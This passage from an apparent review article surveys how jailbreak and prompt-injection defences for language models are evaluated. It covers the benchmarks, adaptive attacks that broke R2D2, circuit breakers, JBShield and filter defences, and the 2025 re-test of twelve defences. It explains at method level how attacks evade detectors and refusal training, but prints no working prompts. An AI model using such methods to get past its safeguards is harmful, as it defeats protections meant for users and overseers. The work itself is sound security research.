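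For GCG and PAIR, the sample page lists 12.8 million and 2,205 "average queries", while the paper's main results give 256,000 and 88 per goal. The larger numbers are consistent with dividing the total queries for all 100 goals by the number of goals solved. PAIR's developers reported two successes for GCG on Llama 2 and four for PAIR, which would give 12.8 million for GCG and about 2,200 for PAIR. If this is the explanation, the column shows the queries per successful jailbreak of the undefended model, even in a row about a defended one.

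### Results for five defences

JailbreakBench includes SmoothLLM, a perplexity filter, Erase-and-Check and two simple input changes. One replaces each word with a synonym with a probability of 5%, and the other deletes words that are not in an English dictionary. On Vicuna, Chao and colleagues measured these success rates:

| Attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter | Erase-and-Check | Synonyms | Dictionary |
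|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80% | 4% | 3% | 17% | 11% | 18% |
| PAIR | 69% | 55% | 69% | 0% | 22% | 61% |
| Popular handwritten prompt | 90% | 73% | 90% | 1% | 17% | 89% |
| Template with random search | 89% | 68% | 88% | 24% | 2% | 91% |

Chao and colleagues call Erase-and-Check the most solid of the three main defences. Its highest ASR for any attack on any of the four models was 25%. They were surprised that synonym substitution did just as well, with a highest rate of 24%. This result shows that finished prompts are sensitive to small changes in wording. Nobody had searched for prompts that survive such changes, so it is too early to conclude that swapping one word in twenty protects a model as well as a safety classifier does.

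A defence can also raise an attack's measured success rate. With synonym substitution, GCG's rate on GPT-4 rose from 4% to 15%. Replacing words may have made some harmful requests harder for the model to recognise.

Other results are almost useless for judging the defences because the attacks rarely succeeded even without one. In six of the benchmark's 16 combinations of attack and undefended model, the ASR was 4% or less. The handwritten prompt, for example, failed on every goal against undefended Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a 0% ASR with a defence added is not evidence that the defence works.

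Chao and colleagues warn that attacks transferred from undefended models "can only provide a lower bound on the worst-case attack success rate". They recommend attacks tailored to each defence and hope that easy access to the five defences will encourage other researchers to develop such attacks.

### Limits of standardisation

Two teams that replay the same prompts on an open model should get nearly the same result if they use the same goals, system prompts, decoding settings and judge. Chao and colleagues found differences of at most 1 to 3 percentage points between running a model locally and through a cloud service. Rates for the same attack are not comparable across benchmarks such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which use different goals, judges and response lengths.

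A benchmark cannot keep a commercial model fixed either. After Chao and colleagues released their prompts, GCG's success rate on the GPT models fell to about 5%. The rate on GPT-4 was already 4%, so the drop must have been on GPT-3.5, where it had been 47%. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI probably patched its models. The old prompts had mostly stopped working, but it would have taken a new search for prompts to tell whether GPT-3.5 had become harder to attack.

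Developers can also tune a defence to a fixed list of attacks. Mazeika and colleagues rank models by their average ASR over the attacks on their list. Seven of the 16 attacks on text models optimise a string of tokens added to the request. A defence that stopped only those seven could lower a model's average considerably while leaving PAIR and handwritten jailbreaks as effective as before. In *AutoJailbreak*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024) object more generally that benchmarks built from existing attacks do not include the strongest possible attack and so cannot measure robustness accurately.

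Public artefacts create a further problem because developers can train on them. Chao and colleagues intended this use, and according to the JailbreakBench website, the artefacts "can expedite safety training for future models". Training on known jailbreaks is a reasonable way to improve a model, but if a team then tests the defence by replaying the same archive, the result may show only that the model has learned those prompts. The submission rules prohibit using the judge but do not prohibit training on the saved prompts.

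### Why to hold out a whole attack family

A team that trains on artefacts might keep some of them for testing, for example by training on GCG prompts for 80 goals and testing on GCG prompts for the other 20. This can detect whether the model has merely memorised individual prompts, but not whether it has learned to recognise GCG. Every prompt in both groups ends in an improbable string, so a model that refuses any request with such an ending will pass without becoming better at recognising harmful requests.

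The perplexity filter has this weakness. In the table above, it reduces GCG's success rate from 80% to 3% but leaves PAIR's at 69%. A team that set the filter's threshold on half of GCG's prompts and tested it on the other half would probably see a similar reduction, but it would see none if it tested the filter on PAIR's prompts instead.

Held-out prompts from an attack family used to develop a defence estimate how it will do against more prompts of that kind. A real attacker can use another kind, so a family that played no part in development matches the threat more closely. That family must also work differently from the ones used in development. AutoPrompt is a poor held-out test for a defence trained on GCG, because both optimise a suffix to make the model begin its reply with a fixed opening. AutoDAN's prompts all descend from a handwritten jailbreak, so they may resemble other handwritten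 jailbreaks in the training data.

### Jailbreak Antidote: replay and re-run side by side

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Antidote*, used JailbreakBench's goals and artefacts to test a defence that changes a model's internal state. They first recorded the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes, for a separate set of harmful and harmless prompts. They then found the direction $d$ along which these states varied most, which they interpret as separating requests the model refuses from those it accepts. When a new prompt arrives, the defence shifts the hidden state $h$ at the prompt's last token towards refusal:

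$$h'=h+\alpha\,(d\odot m).$$

The mask $m$ keeps the 5% of components with the largest values in $d$ and sets the rest to zero, $\odot$ multiplies component by component, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift. Shen and colleagues used no jailbreak prompts to find $d$, so $d$ itself cannot have been fitted to the artefacts. But they tried 20 strengths for each model and describe no separate set of attacks for choosing among them.

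Their main comparison tests ten attacks on nine models by replaying prompts from earlier studies. JailbreakBench's own prompts came from Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, none of which is among the nine, so these prompts could fail on a new model even without a defence. On Llama 3 8B, the average ASR was 31.1% without the defence and 0.6% with it. Results on other models ranged from 0% on Llama 3 70B to 28.2% on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 1.5 7B. The Gemma and Qwen rows contain the same eight safety figures, so one of them is probably a copying error.

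Shen and colleagues also re-ran three attacks with the defence in place and its settings fixed. They report the share of attacks blocked. The table below shows their results converted to attack success rates without and with the defence.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 54% → 17% | 22% → 9% | 33% → 14% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 30% → 14% | 15% → 7% | 24% → 13% |
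| Llama 3 8B | 27% → 7% | 11% → 5% | 22% → 9% |

Llama 3 8B is the only model in both experiments. The 0.6% average covers more attacks than the re-run did, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable, but it limits how well the replayed GCG and PAIR prompts can have worked. If all attacks count equally in the average, the success rates for those replayed prompts add up to at most about 7 percentage points. The rates added up to 12 when Shen and colleagues re-ran the two attacks, so at least one attack did better with a new search.

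The re-run still supports the defence, because all nine success rates fell by about half or more. It is also a fairer test than a GCG re-run against SmoothLLM would be, because adding a fixed amount to the hidden state does not block the gradient and GCG can search normally. Shen and colleagues call these attacks adaptive, but they did not change the algorithms to suit the defence or report search budgets. They also re-ran the attacks only against their own method, so their claim that it outperforms six other defences rests on the replay test alone.

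Success rates can differ widely between tests that share a set of goals, even when the model is undefended. On Llama 2 7B Chat, GCG succeeded 54% of the time in this experiment and 3% of the time in the tests by Chao and colleagues. The two teams used different judges, and their attack settings or system prompts may have differed too.

### The benchmarks in 2026

Both benchmarks remain in use. JailbreakBench's dataset page showed about 30,000 downloads in May 2026, although Chao and colleagues last updated the benchmark's goals in September 2024. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) includes HarmBench as a standardised framework.

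Newer benchmarks have moved away from fixed prompts. Jain, Hartmann and Li observe in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a 2026 benchmark for language-model agents, that most safety benchmarks still use attacks collected before the test. In their benchmark, an attacker model sees the defender's earlier responses and can change its approach between rounds.

The research organisation FAR.AI measures the cost of breaking a model instead of a success rate. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes how FAR.AI's researchers broke known jailbreaks into components and wrote a program that recombines them into many new attacks. They then estimated how much an attacker using this program would have to spend to find an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. The cost varied more than a hundredfold between models. Merely blocking well-known prompts improves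 a model's result less under this design, but the estimate still depends on the attacks the program can build. An attacker with a better method might pay much less, so the estimated cost can overstate a model's robustness, just as a low ASR can.

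## Adapting an attack to a defence, and the first re-tests of 2024

A benchmark can give every team the same goals, judge and attack code, but it cannot supply an adapted attack in advance, because that attack depends on the defence. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, first released in 2024, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) found that no single method worked well enough against every model they tested. The evaluator therefore has to work out how each part of the defence could make the attack's search fail, and change the search so that a failure is evidence about the defence.

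### What an adapted test has to get right

The test has to cover the whole defended system and count a success only when the prompt gets past every part of it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, attacked four detectors that read a model's internal signals. They combine success against the model and evasion of the detector in one figure,

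$$\mathrm{eASR}=\mathrm{ASR}\cdot(1-\mathrm{TPR}),$$

where ASR here ignores the detector and TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of attack prompts that the detector flags. The product equals the share of prompts that do both only if the two events are independent. In general the true share $J$ can lie anywhere in the range

$$\max(0,\ \mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{TPR})\ \le\ J\ \le\ \min(\mathrm{ASR},\ 1-\mathrm{TPR}).$$

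If half the prompts jailbreak the model and the detector flags half, multiplying the jailbreak rate by the share of prompts not flagged gives 25%. The true share of prompts that both jailbreak the model and evade the detector is 0% if the detector flags exactly the prompts that work, and 50% if it flags only the others. Counting the prompts that do both avoids having to assume that the two rates are independent. That assumption matters little for HiddenDetect, one of the four detectors, because it flagged so few prompts. An adapted GCG attack jailbroke Llama 2 on 81% of prompts, and the reported product of 78% implies that HiddenDetect flagged only about 4%, so the true share is between 77% and 81%.

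If a defence alters each prompt at random, the search should score each candidate over several random draws, and the evaluator should test the final prompt on new draws. Even a system without a random defence can give a noisy signal. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed, and the output probabilities still varied, which made their search less effective. They also found that their unadapted attack did not work on Llama 2 7B Chat defended by SmoothLLM. They concluded that breaking SmoothLLM would take a new attack, not that it is robust.

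When a step in the defence has no usable gradient, the evaluator can replace it with a differentiable approximation, as BPDA does for images, or use a search that needs no gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues use random search, which changes a few tokens of a suffix at random and keeps the change if the model becomes more likely to begin its reply with a chosen word. Any method should take its feedback from the defended system, as in a re-run attack.

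The last requirement is that the search must have a fair chance to finish. On Llama 2 7B Chat, a handwritten template from Andriushchenko and colleagues succeeded on none of 50 goals, and random search raised the success rate to about 50%. They then started the search for each harder goal with a suffix that had worked on an easier one, and the rate reached 100%. Both searches used the same model and algorithm, so the 50% rate reflected where the search started and when it stopped, not a limit on what an attacker could do.

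### What an unadapted GCG or PAIR run leaves unmeasured

Re-running GCG or PAIR on the defended system meets only some of these requirements, and what it misses depends on the kind of defence.

| Defence | Left unmeasured by an unadapted GCG run | Left unmeasured by an unadapted PAIR run |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Whether prompts that don't end in an optimised suffix work | Whether kinds of prompt that the attacker model seldom writes would work |
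| System prompt | Whether a readable argument can override the instructions | Whether someone who knows the exact instructions could exploit their wording |
| Input change | Whether some suffix survives the change, since the search has no gradient through it | Whether a prompt works reliably, since each reply reflects only one random draw |
| Filter | Whether ordinary-looking text can pass, since the loss has no term for the filter | How close a blocked prompt came to passing, since the attacker model sees only that it failed |

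Andriushchenko and colleagues still consider a plain GCG or random-search run enough for a quick evaluation with few resources. They recommend adaptive attacks for a thorough evaluation and would add human testers before a model is released.

### R2D2: robust to the attack it trained against

R2D2 shows what can go wrong in the first row of the table. GCG took 20 minutes to produce one prompt for a model of this size, too long to start afresh at every training step. Mazeika and colleagues therefore kept a pool of 180 prompts. At each of 500 training steps they drew eight from the pool, improved them with five steps of GCG against the current model, and then updated the model to resist them. For a prompt $x$ with target opening $t$, the training minimises two losses:

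$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}}=-\log\big(1-p(t\mid x)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}}=-\log p(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x).$$

The first loss penalises the model for giving the opening that GCG optimises for, and the second rewards a fixed refusal. A third loss, on ordinary instructions, keeps the model useful. GCG generated all the adversarial prompts, so each consisted of a request and an optimised suffix.

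GCG had an ASR of 5.9% on the finished model, and its loss stayed high. A high loss can mean that few working suffixes exist or that the search cannot find them. Either way, it is evidence only about suffixes that make the model produce the chosen opening. Because the training helped less against PAIR and TAP, Mazeika and colleagues suggested training on several kinds of attack. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) later compared R2D2 with a version of Mistral 7B that had ordinary refusal training, and found that R2D2's advantage was much larger against GCG than against PAIR. GCG succeeded on 7.8% of goals for R2D2 and 88.7% for the ordinary model, while PAIR succeeded on 59.9% and 69.5%.

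Andriushchenko and colleagues began with their usual template and suffix, and got almost nowhere. They suspected that R2D2 had learned to refuse one prompt structure, a request followed by a suffix, so they switched to a prompt that includes an example for the model to imitate. These are their results on 50 goals, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Attack on R2D2 | Goals reached | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Usual template | 4 | 8% |
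| Usual template with random search | 6 | 12% |
| Prompt with an example | 45 | 90% |
| Prompt with an example and random search | 50 | 100% |

Changing the form of the prompt made the attack succeed on 41 more goals, before any search. Random search then added the last five, compared with only two on the usual template. The new prompt was less effective on Llama 2, which suggests that it exploited a weakness particular to R2D2.

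These four rows use the same goals and judge, so comparing them with each other is sounder than comparing them with earlier results. Mazeika and colleagues had measured 61% for TAP, the best previous attack, but they used different goals and a different judge. A top score from GPT-4 doesn't guarantee that an answer would help an attacker. Andriushchenko and colleagues checked their results with three other judges, which gave near-perfect success rates in almost all cases.

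Attacks that used output probabilities were judged successful against R2D2 on all 50 goals, so R2D2's true gain against an attacker who can see those probabilities cannot be above zero, apart from judge error. An attacker with only a chat window could use the 90% prompt, which limits the true gain to 10 percentage points. GCG's 5.9% success rate on R2D2 was measured correctly, but it was a poor estimate of how often other attacks could succeed.

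### How circuit breakers work

Zou, Phan and colleagues proposed circuit breakers, a defence they hoped would not depend on the attack. It trains the model further, targeting its hidden states instead of the text of a refusal. They reasoned that a model must pass through certain states to write a harmful answer, whatever the prompt. If training disrupts those states, the answer should break down even after a successful jailbreak.

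Write $h(x)$ for the original model's hidden state on a text $x$ and $h'(x)$ for that of the model in training. On harmful texts the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_s=\max\big(0,\ \cos(h(x),h'(x))\big),$$

which reaches zero when the new state is at right angles to the old one. On ordinary texts it minimises the distance $\lVert h(x)-h'(x)\rVert_2$, so that the model keeps its abilities. The weight shifts gradually from the first loss to the second.

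On HarmBench goals, circuit breakers cut GCG's success rate from 88.7% to 11.2% on Mistral 7B and from 44.5% to 2.5% on Llama 3 8B. PAIR's success rate fell from 69.5% to 23.3% on Mistral and from 18.7% to 7.5% on Llama. Zou, Phan and colleagues did not use these attacks in training, but they chose the training settings using saved attack prompts from HarmBench's development goals.

Zou, Phan and colleagues also tested an embedding-space attack, which gives the attacker far more freedom. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. In this attack, the attacker chooses these numbers directly instead of choosing tokens. Because the numbers vary continuously, the attacker can follow the gradient in small steps, as in an attack on an image classifier, and the result need not correspond to any text. They call this threat model unrealistically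 strong and used it to approximate the worst case. The attack succeeded on 15.7% of goals for Mistral and 9.6% for Llama 3, which seemed to be unusually good evidence of robustness.

### Correcting the embedding-space attack

The same attack reached 92.1% on the undefended Mistral and 80.4% on the undefended Llama 3, even though nothing limited how far it could change the embeddings. This fails a sanity check from image research, which is that an unlimited attack should always succeed. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, therefore doubted the low rates on the defended models, though they conceded that the rule might not apply to language models. They made three corrections and did no further tuning.

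The original optimiser was very sensitive to step size, so Schwinn and Geisler replaced it with one that uses only the sign of each gradient component. They also started the search from a meaningful instruction instead of a row of identical letters. With the original start, the models often produced the target opening and then went on repeating the letter, which met the search's objective without giving a harmful answer. A poor loss function causes the same kind of failure in image attacks. They generated a response after every five steps of the search, for a total of 20 responses per goal, and counted the goal as reached if any response succeeded.

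| Embedding-space attack | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| New optimiser and starting point, 20 responses per goal | 100% | 100% |

The first two corrections together raised the attack success rate by about 42 percentage points on each model, without requiring more resources from the attacker. Schwinn and Geisler did not report them separately, so it is unclear whether the optimiser or the starting point mattered more. This increase is the clearest evidence that the original test was flawed, because the rule for success stayed the same.

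The 20 responses added another 43 points on Mistral and 48 on Llama 3, but they changed the scoring rule as well as the attack. With 20 independent attempts, even a 20% chance of success per response would give a 99% chance of at least one success. Although the real responses came from successive stages of one search and were not independent, the effect is similar. The rule is fair for an attacker who runs the model privately and can discard failures, but the original 15.7% and 9.6% used a different rule. No one tested the 20 responses with the old optimiser and starting point, so the 43 and 48 points apply only on top of the other corrections.

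More responses also give the judge more chances to count a failure as a success. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 randomly chosen responses by hand and found one such error, though other responses for the same goal had worked. They also found three successes among 20 responses that the judge had rejected. They conclude that the judge probably did not inflate the success rate, which is reasonable, though the samples are small.

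### What the 100% applies to

The corrected attack also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers: Llama 2 7B Chat, Vicuna 7B and an earlier Mistral 7B. Zou, Phan and colleagues did not add the defence to any of these exact models, but the result suggests that the attack defeats open models in general. The test shows that the original robustness figures came from a weak attack and that circuit breakers do not stop this one. It cannot rank the models, since they all scored 100%, so it does not show that circuit breakers make a model worse than its competitors.

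It reveals even less about attacks by text. Every text prompt corresponds to some sequence of embeddings, so an attacker who may choose any embeddings can do everything that a text attacker can do and more. If $W$ is the worst-case ASR,

$$W_{\text{text}}(S)\le W_{\text{embedding}}(S).$$

If the worst-case success rate for embedding attacks had been low, no text attack could therefore have exceeded it, which is why the original claim was so attractive. With a worst case of 100%, the success rate of text attacks might be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

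Only someone who runs the model can supply embeddings, so the attack is relevant mainly to models with public weights. Even with those models, an attacker could instead do a little further training, which Andriushchenko and colleagues point out is enough to make them answer harmful requests. Schwinn and Geisler recommend the embedding-space attack as a sanity check. They mention that other evaluators had begun to find handwritten jailbreaks for circuit breakers, but give no success rates. The re-test with adapted text attacks came only in 2025.

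### JBShield: a detector that needed two signals

In both 2024 cases the defence changed the model's weights. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, instead watch the hidden states of an unchanged model for signs of a jailbreak. They use saved prompts to find two directions among those states. The "toxic" direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the "jailbreak" direction separates jailbreak prompts from plain harmful requests. For a new prompt, the detector computes how closely its hidden states match each direction. If $s_t$ and $s_j$ are the two scores and $T_t$ and $T_j$ their thresholds, then

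$$\text{flag the prompt}\iff s_t\ge T_t\ \text{ and }\ s_j\ge T_j.$$

A second component mitigates attacks by shifting the hidden states to strengthen the toxic signal and weaken the jailbreak signal, so that the model generates its own refusal. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues report that JBShield lowered the average ASR from 61% to 2% across five models and nine attacks.

The original JBShield paper also reports an adapted GCG attack, which scored 0% on Llama 3 8B. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), the original paper does not describe that attack's loss in detail, and its code was not public. Readers therefore could not check whether the search had a sensible objective or had run for long enough.

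*Revisiting JBShield* re-tests the defence on the same model, using 100 HarmBench goals and up to 600 search steps per goal. The attacker knows the detector's directions and thresholds. The attack swaps tokens as GCG does but replaces GCG's objective. For each of four objectives, the table gives the number of goals for which the response was harmful and the detector did not flag the prompt.

| Objective of the search | Suffixes produced | Goals reached |
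|---|---|---|
| Reduce refusal | 98 | 6 |
| Lower the jailbreak score | 100 | 0 |
| Lower the toxic score | 94 | 47 |
| Reduce refusal and lower the toxic score | 88 | 47 |

The first two rows show why an attack must get past every component to count as a success. Reducing refusal alone produced prompts that JBShield nearly always flagged. Lowering the jailbreak score alone got every prompt past the detector within a few steps, but none led to a harmful response. The combined attack evaded detection even though the jailbreak score stayed above its threshold on every suffix, because the detection rule requires both signals and the attack had removed the toxic signal.

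The paper reports a success rate of 53.4% for the combined attack and 50.0% for the attack that only lowers the toxic score. These are percentages of the suffixes each attack produced (88 and 94), not of the 100 goals. Both attacks succeeded on 47 goals, so the results do not show that adding the refusal objective helped against the detector.

The figure of 47 is also conservative. The combined search stopped once the toxic score was below its threshold and the reply was not a refusal, using about 40 of its 600 steps on average. The judge did not count 41 of the resulting 88 suffixes as successes. If the search had continued until the reply was harmful, it might have reached more goals.

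The attack's reported success rate against the mitigation component was 30.7%, or 27 goals. This is lower than against the detector because mitigation does not require both signals. It still weakened the jailbreak signal, which the attack had left in place and had no term in its objective to protect. The weakness did not depend on one choice of calibration prompts. When the experimenters rebuilt JBShield with between 10 and 50 examples of each type of prompt and re-ran the attack each time, the attack reached between 38 and 59 goals against the detector and between 23 and 35 against mitigation.

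### The rebuilt defence and its own adapted test

*Revisiting JBShield* then proposes a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It uses a "refusal direction", which earlier research had linked to whether a model refuses, and measures how closely the hidden states match it at three layers and five token positions. This gives 15 numbers for each prompt. RTV compares them with the numbers for known harmless and known harmful requests, using the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much each number normally varies and how they vary together. If $d_+$ and $d_-$ are the distances from the two groups, RTV flags a prompt when

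$$\min(d_+,d_-)>T.$$

A plain harmful request passes, because the model should refuse it anyway. A jailbreak prompt should resemble neither group.

RTV flagged all 164 prompts that the attack had produced against JBShield, but this test only replayed existing prompts. *Revisiting JBShield* also reports two attacks adapted to RTV, which succeeded on 4% and 7% of goals. The stronger one used an average of 514.5 of its 600 steps. The paper attributes this to a conflict between making the model comply and keeping the 15 numbers normal. However, a search that is still running when its budget ends is also a standard sign that the attack was stopped too early, and a longer run would help to distinguish the two explanations.

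The attack's objective raises a more basic doubt. It includes a penalty intended to pull the prompt towards the harmless group, which the paper prints as

$$\frac{\lambda}{d_+^2+\epsilon},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The penalty shrinks as $d_+$ grows. A search that minimises it would push the prompt away from the harmless group, which is the opposite of what the paper intends. This may be only a misprint, and the code that would settle it was due for release after peer review. But in a pilot on 20 goals, the smallest of five weights worked best, as one would expect if the penalty was hindering the attack. Other explanations are possible, such as a large penalty distracting the search from the jailbreak. In any case, a best value at the edge of the range is a reason to try smaller ones.

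An older attack may succeed more often than either adapted one. RTV flagged 58% of 50 saved PAIR prompts and 72% of AutoDAN's, against 77% and 97% for JBShield, which had the advantage of being calibrated on examples of each attack. RTV's miss rate is not an ASR, because the paper does not report how many of the 21 PAIR prompts it missed also got a harmful answer. If more than four did, PAIR's success rate on those 50 prompts would exceed the strongest adapted attack's 7%. All the RTV experiments used Llama 3 8B, and none used an embedding-space attack, a type that had already defeated other detectors that rely on Mahalanobis distance.

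Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also propose a defence after attacking other detectors. It ranks a prompt's nearest harmless neighbours at each layer and looks for unusual changes in the ranking. Under an adapted attack on Vicuna 7B, it flagged 85% of jailbreak prompts. Rankings change in jumps, so they have no useful gradient, and an attack built on GCG must replace them with a smoother approximation. The 85% therefore depends partly on how good that approximation was, just as measured robustness did for image defences with obfuscated gradients.

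## Twelve defences re-tested in 2025, and the dispute over which attacker to assume

The 2024 re-tests each examined one defence, so circuit breakers might have been weaker than a typical defence. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, fourteen researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked twelve recent defences in a single study, later published at USENIX Security 2026. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

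Only two of the twelve, circuit breakers and Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), are jailbreak defences. The other ten target prompt injection, where the attacker is a third party and not the user.

### Four ways to search

Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack, all of which propose, score and select prompts in a loop, as the attacks of 2023 did.

The researchers ran GCG, the gradient attack, only against RPO because they consider gradient methods unreliable on text. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model wrote a prompt, received the defended system's response and a score, and revised the prompt over five rounds. It repeated this in 32 separate sessions for each case, and training then adjusted its weights to make high-scoring prompts more likely. The attacker model had no safety training, and its instructions included the methods section of the paper that proposed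 the defence.

The search attack is a genetic algorithm in which Gemini 2.5 Pro writes new candidates. A second model rates each result from 1 to 10, and the search sends up to 800 queries per scenario. When the defence is a filter, the attack also receives the filter's confidence score.

The fourth family of attacks came from more than 500 people in an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They could see the target model's reasoning and actions but did not know which defence, if any, was in place.

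### Results for the twelve defences

Eight of the rows below give results on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as email and a calendar while an attacker tries to misdirect it. Nasr and colleagues used 80 of its scenarios. For seven of the eight defences, the table shows results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, and the earlier result is the success rate of AgentDojo's own static attack. The eighth, MetaSecAlign, is itself a trained model, and its earlier result is the published one.

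| Defence | How it works | Earlier result | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Optimised system prompt | – | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Training on hidden states | 2.5% and 11.2% (GCG, two models) | 100% |
| StruQ | Training to ignore injected instructions | – | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training to ignore injected instructions | 2% | 96% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% |
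| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Almost no missed attacks | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |

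Without any defence, the static attack succeeded on 30% of scenarios with Gemini and the search attack on 100%. PIGuard appeared to lower the success rate by 30 percentage points under the static attack and still lowered it by 29 under the search attack, because the undefended rate rose along with the defended one. MELON's reduction fell from 30 points to 11. The search-attack figures are upper limits on the true reductions for this set of scenarios, since the search succeeded on every scenario when there was no defence.

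The static attack scored 0% against GPT-5 Mini with every defence and with no defence, so its results can't be used to compare the defences. The search attack succeeded on 75% of scenarios with no defence, 75% with PromptGuard and 49% with PIGuard.

### Knowledge of the defence and strength of the search

Nasr and colleagues argue for attacks that take the defence's design into account, but much of the increase in attack success came from searching harder. The results for MELON on Llama 3.3 70B show the two effects separately. The static attack succeeded on 23% of scenarios, and the search attack, with no information about MELON, succeeded on 76%. When the model writing the candidate injections was also told how MELON worked, it soon found injections that took effect in the real run but not in the comparison run, and success rose to 95%.

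Nasr and colleagues followed the original GCG implementation against RPO, using no special knowledge, and reached 96%, close to the 98% of the reinforcement-learning attack. This report therefore counts it as a re-run attack rather than an adapted one. RPO's developers had optimised its system prompt against earlier attacks, but this did not protect it against a new search.

An experimenter who stopped the reinforcement-learning attack on Data Sentinel early would have recorded another failure. The attack did badly at first because the system immediately refused its simple prompts. Midway through training it found a few prompts that partly worked, and it then improved rapidly.

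On the HarmBench goals tested, the new rates imply that, of the two jailbreak defences, circuit breakers gave no benefit against this kind of attacker and RPO lowered the attack's success rate by at most two percentage points. The attack used the HarmBench classifier's score as feedback, which can favour prompts that fool the classifier, but Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand. The attack also used the probabilities that the model gave to a harmful reply, which anyone can obtain for a model with public weights but not through a chat window alone.

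### People against the automated search

The search attack and the human competition overlapped on 29 AgentDojo scenarios. The search succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries, while at least one human participant succeeded on each of the 29.

This compares hundreds of people making independent attempts with a search that had one attempt per scenario and no restarts. Nasr and colleagues note that the search's results varied a lot from run to run, so several runs would probably have solved more. Of the three people who tried every scenario, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The search's 69% was still well short of the worst case, because people in the competition found working attacks for the other nine scenarios too.

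The competition also produced success rates per submission, which are much harder to interpret. With PromptGuard, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Participants decided what to submit and how often, and the scoring rewarded shorter prompts, so anyone with a working prompt had a reason to keep submitting variants. Other reported rates are 0.0%, even though participants beat every challenge. This may be due to rounding or to the competition's stricter scoring rule, which also required the model to finish the user's own task.

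*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why people do so well at jailbreaking language models when they never did against image classifiers. Many successful jailbreaks rely on role-play, social engineering or a long conversation, which are hard to express as a loss that a program can minimise. Because text is discrete and the objective is only a proxy, automated optimisation can be little better than random search.

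### Choice of defences and attacks

Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure where they could, so the benchmarks differ. For each defence, they picked the attack they thought most likely to work. That is a sensible way to find out whether a defence can be broken, but it means that 100% for circuit breakers and 71% for PIGuard come from different attacks on different tasks, and they do not offer their figures as a ranking.

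Nasr and colleagues also left out defences that fix the model's plan before it reads any untrusted text. An injected instruction cannot change such a plan, so the attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. They say these defences suit only a limited set of tasks and make the system noticeably less useful. The twelve results therefore cover defences that try to make a model resist or recognise bad text, but not every way of limiting the damage from it.

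The study would be hard for other researchers to repeat because its reinforcement-learning attack used a closed model without safety training, and because Nasr and colleagues set no limit on computing resources.

### Which attacker should a test assume?

Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no limit on the attacker's resources, because they wanted to learn whether each defence works rather than how much effort it takes to break. They follow the convention in computer security of assuming an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power. Some systems are secure because breaking them would take more computing power than any existing technology can provide. A defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours does not have that kind of security.

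The opposing argument is that a provider running a model on its own servers sees every query, can limit how many a user sends and can close accounts, so an attack that needs thousands of attempts may never finish. OpenAI suspended the account of Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) during preliminary experiments for *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, although they had a research grant for this type of testing. They criticise Nasr and colleagues for using unrealistic amounts of computing and for adapting attacks by hand, and they count queries to the target as part of the resources an attack uses.

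The two positions are closer than they look. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, and Limbach and colleagues want a strong attack that takes fewer resources to run, not a return to old prompts. They disagree about which attacks belong in $A$, the set over which the worst-case ASR is the maximum.

Image researchers settled by convention which attacks to allow, setting a small limit on pixel changes. Rando and colleagues point out that jailbreaks have no equivalent limit, because a harmful answer is unwanted whatever the prompt was. Some limit is still necessary, because asking a model to repeat a harmful text also produces harmful output but reveals no weakness. The range of attacks grows further if attackers are allowed to retrain the model, as they can when its weights are public. Two teams that assume different attackers can therefore disagree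 about whether a defence works, even if they agree on every measurement.

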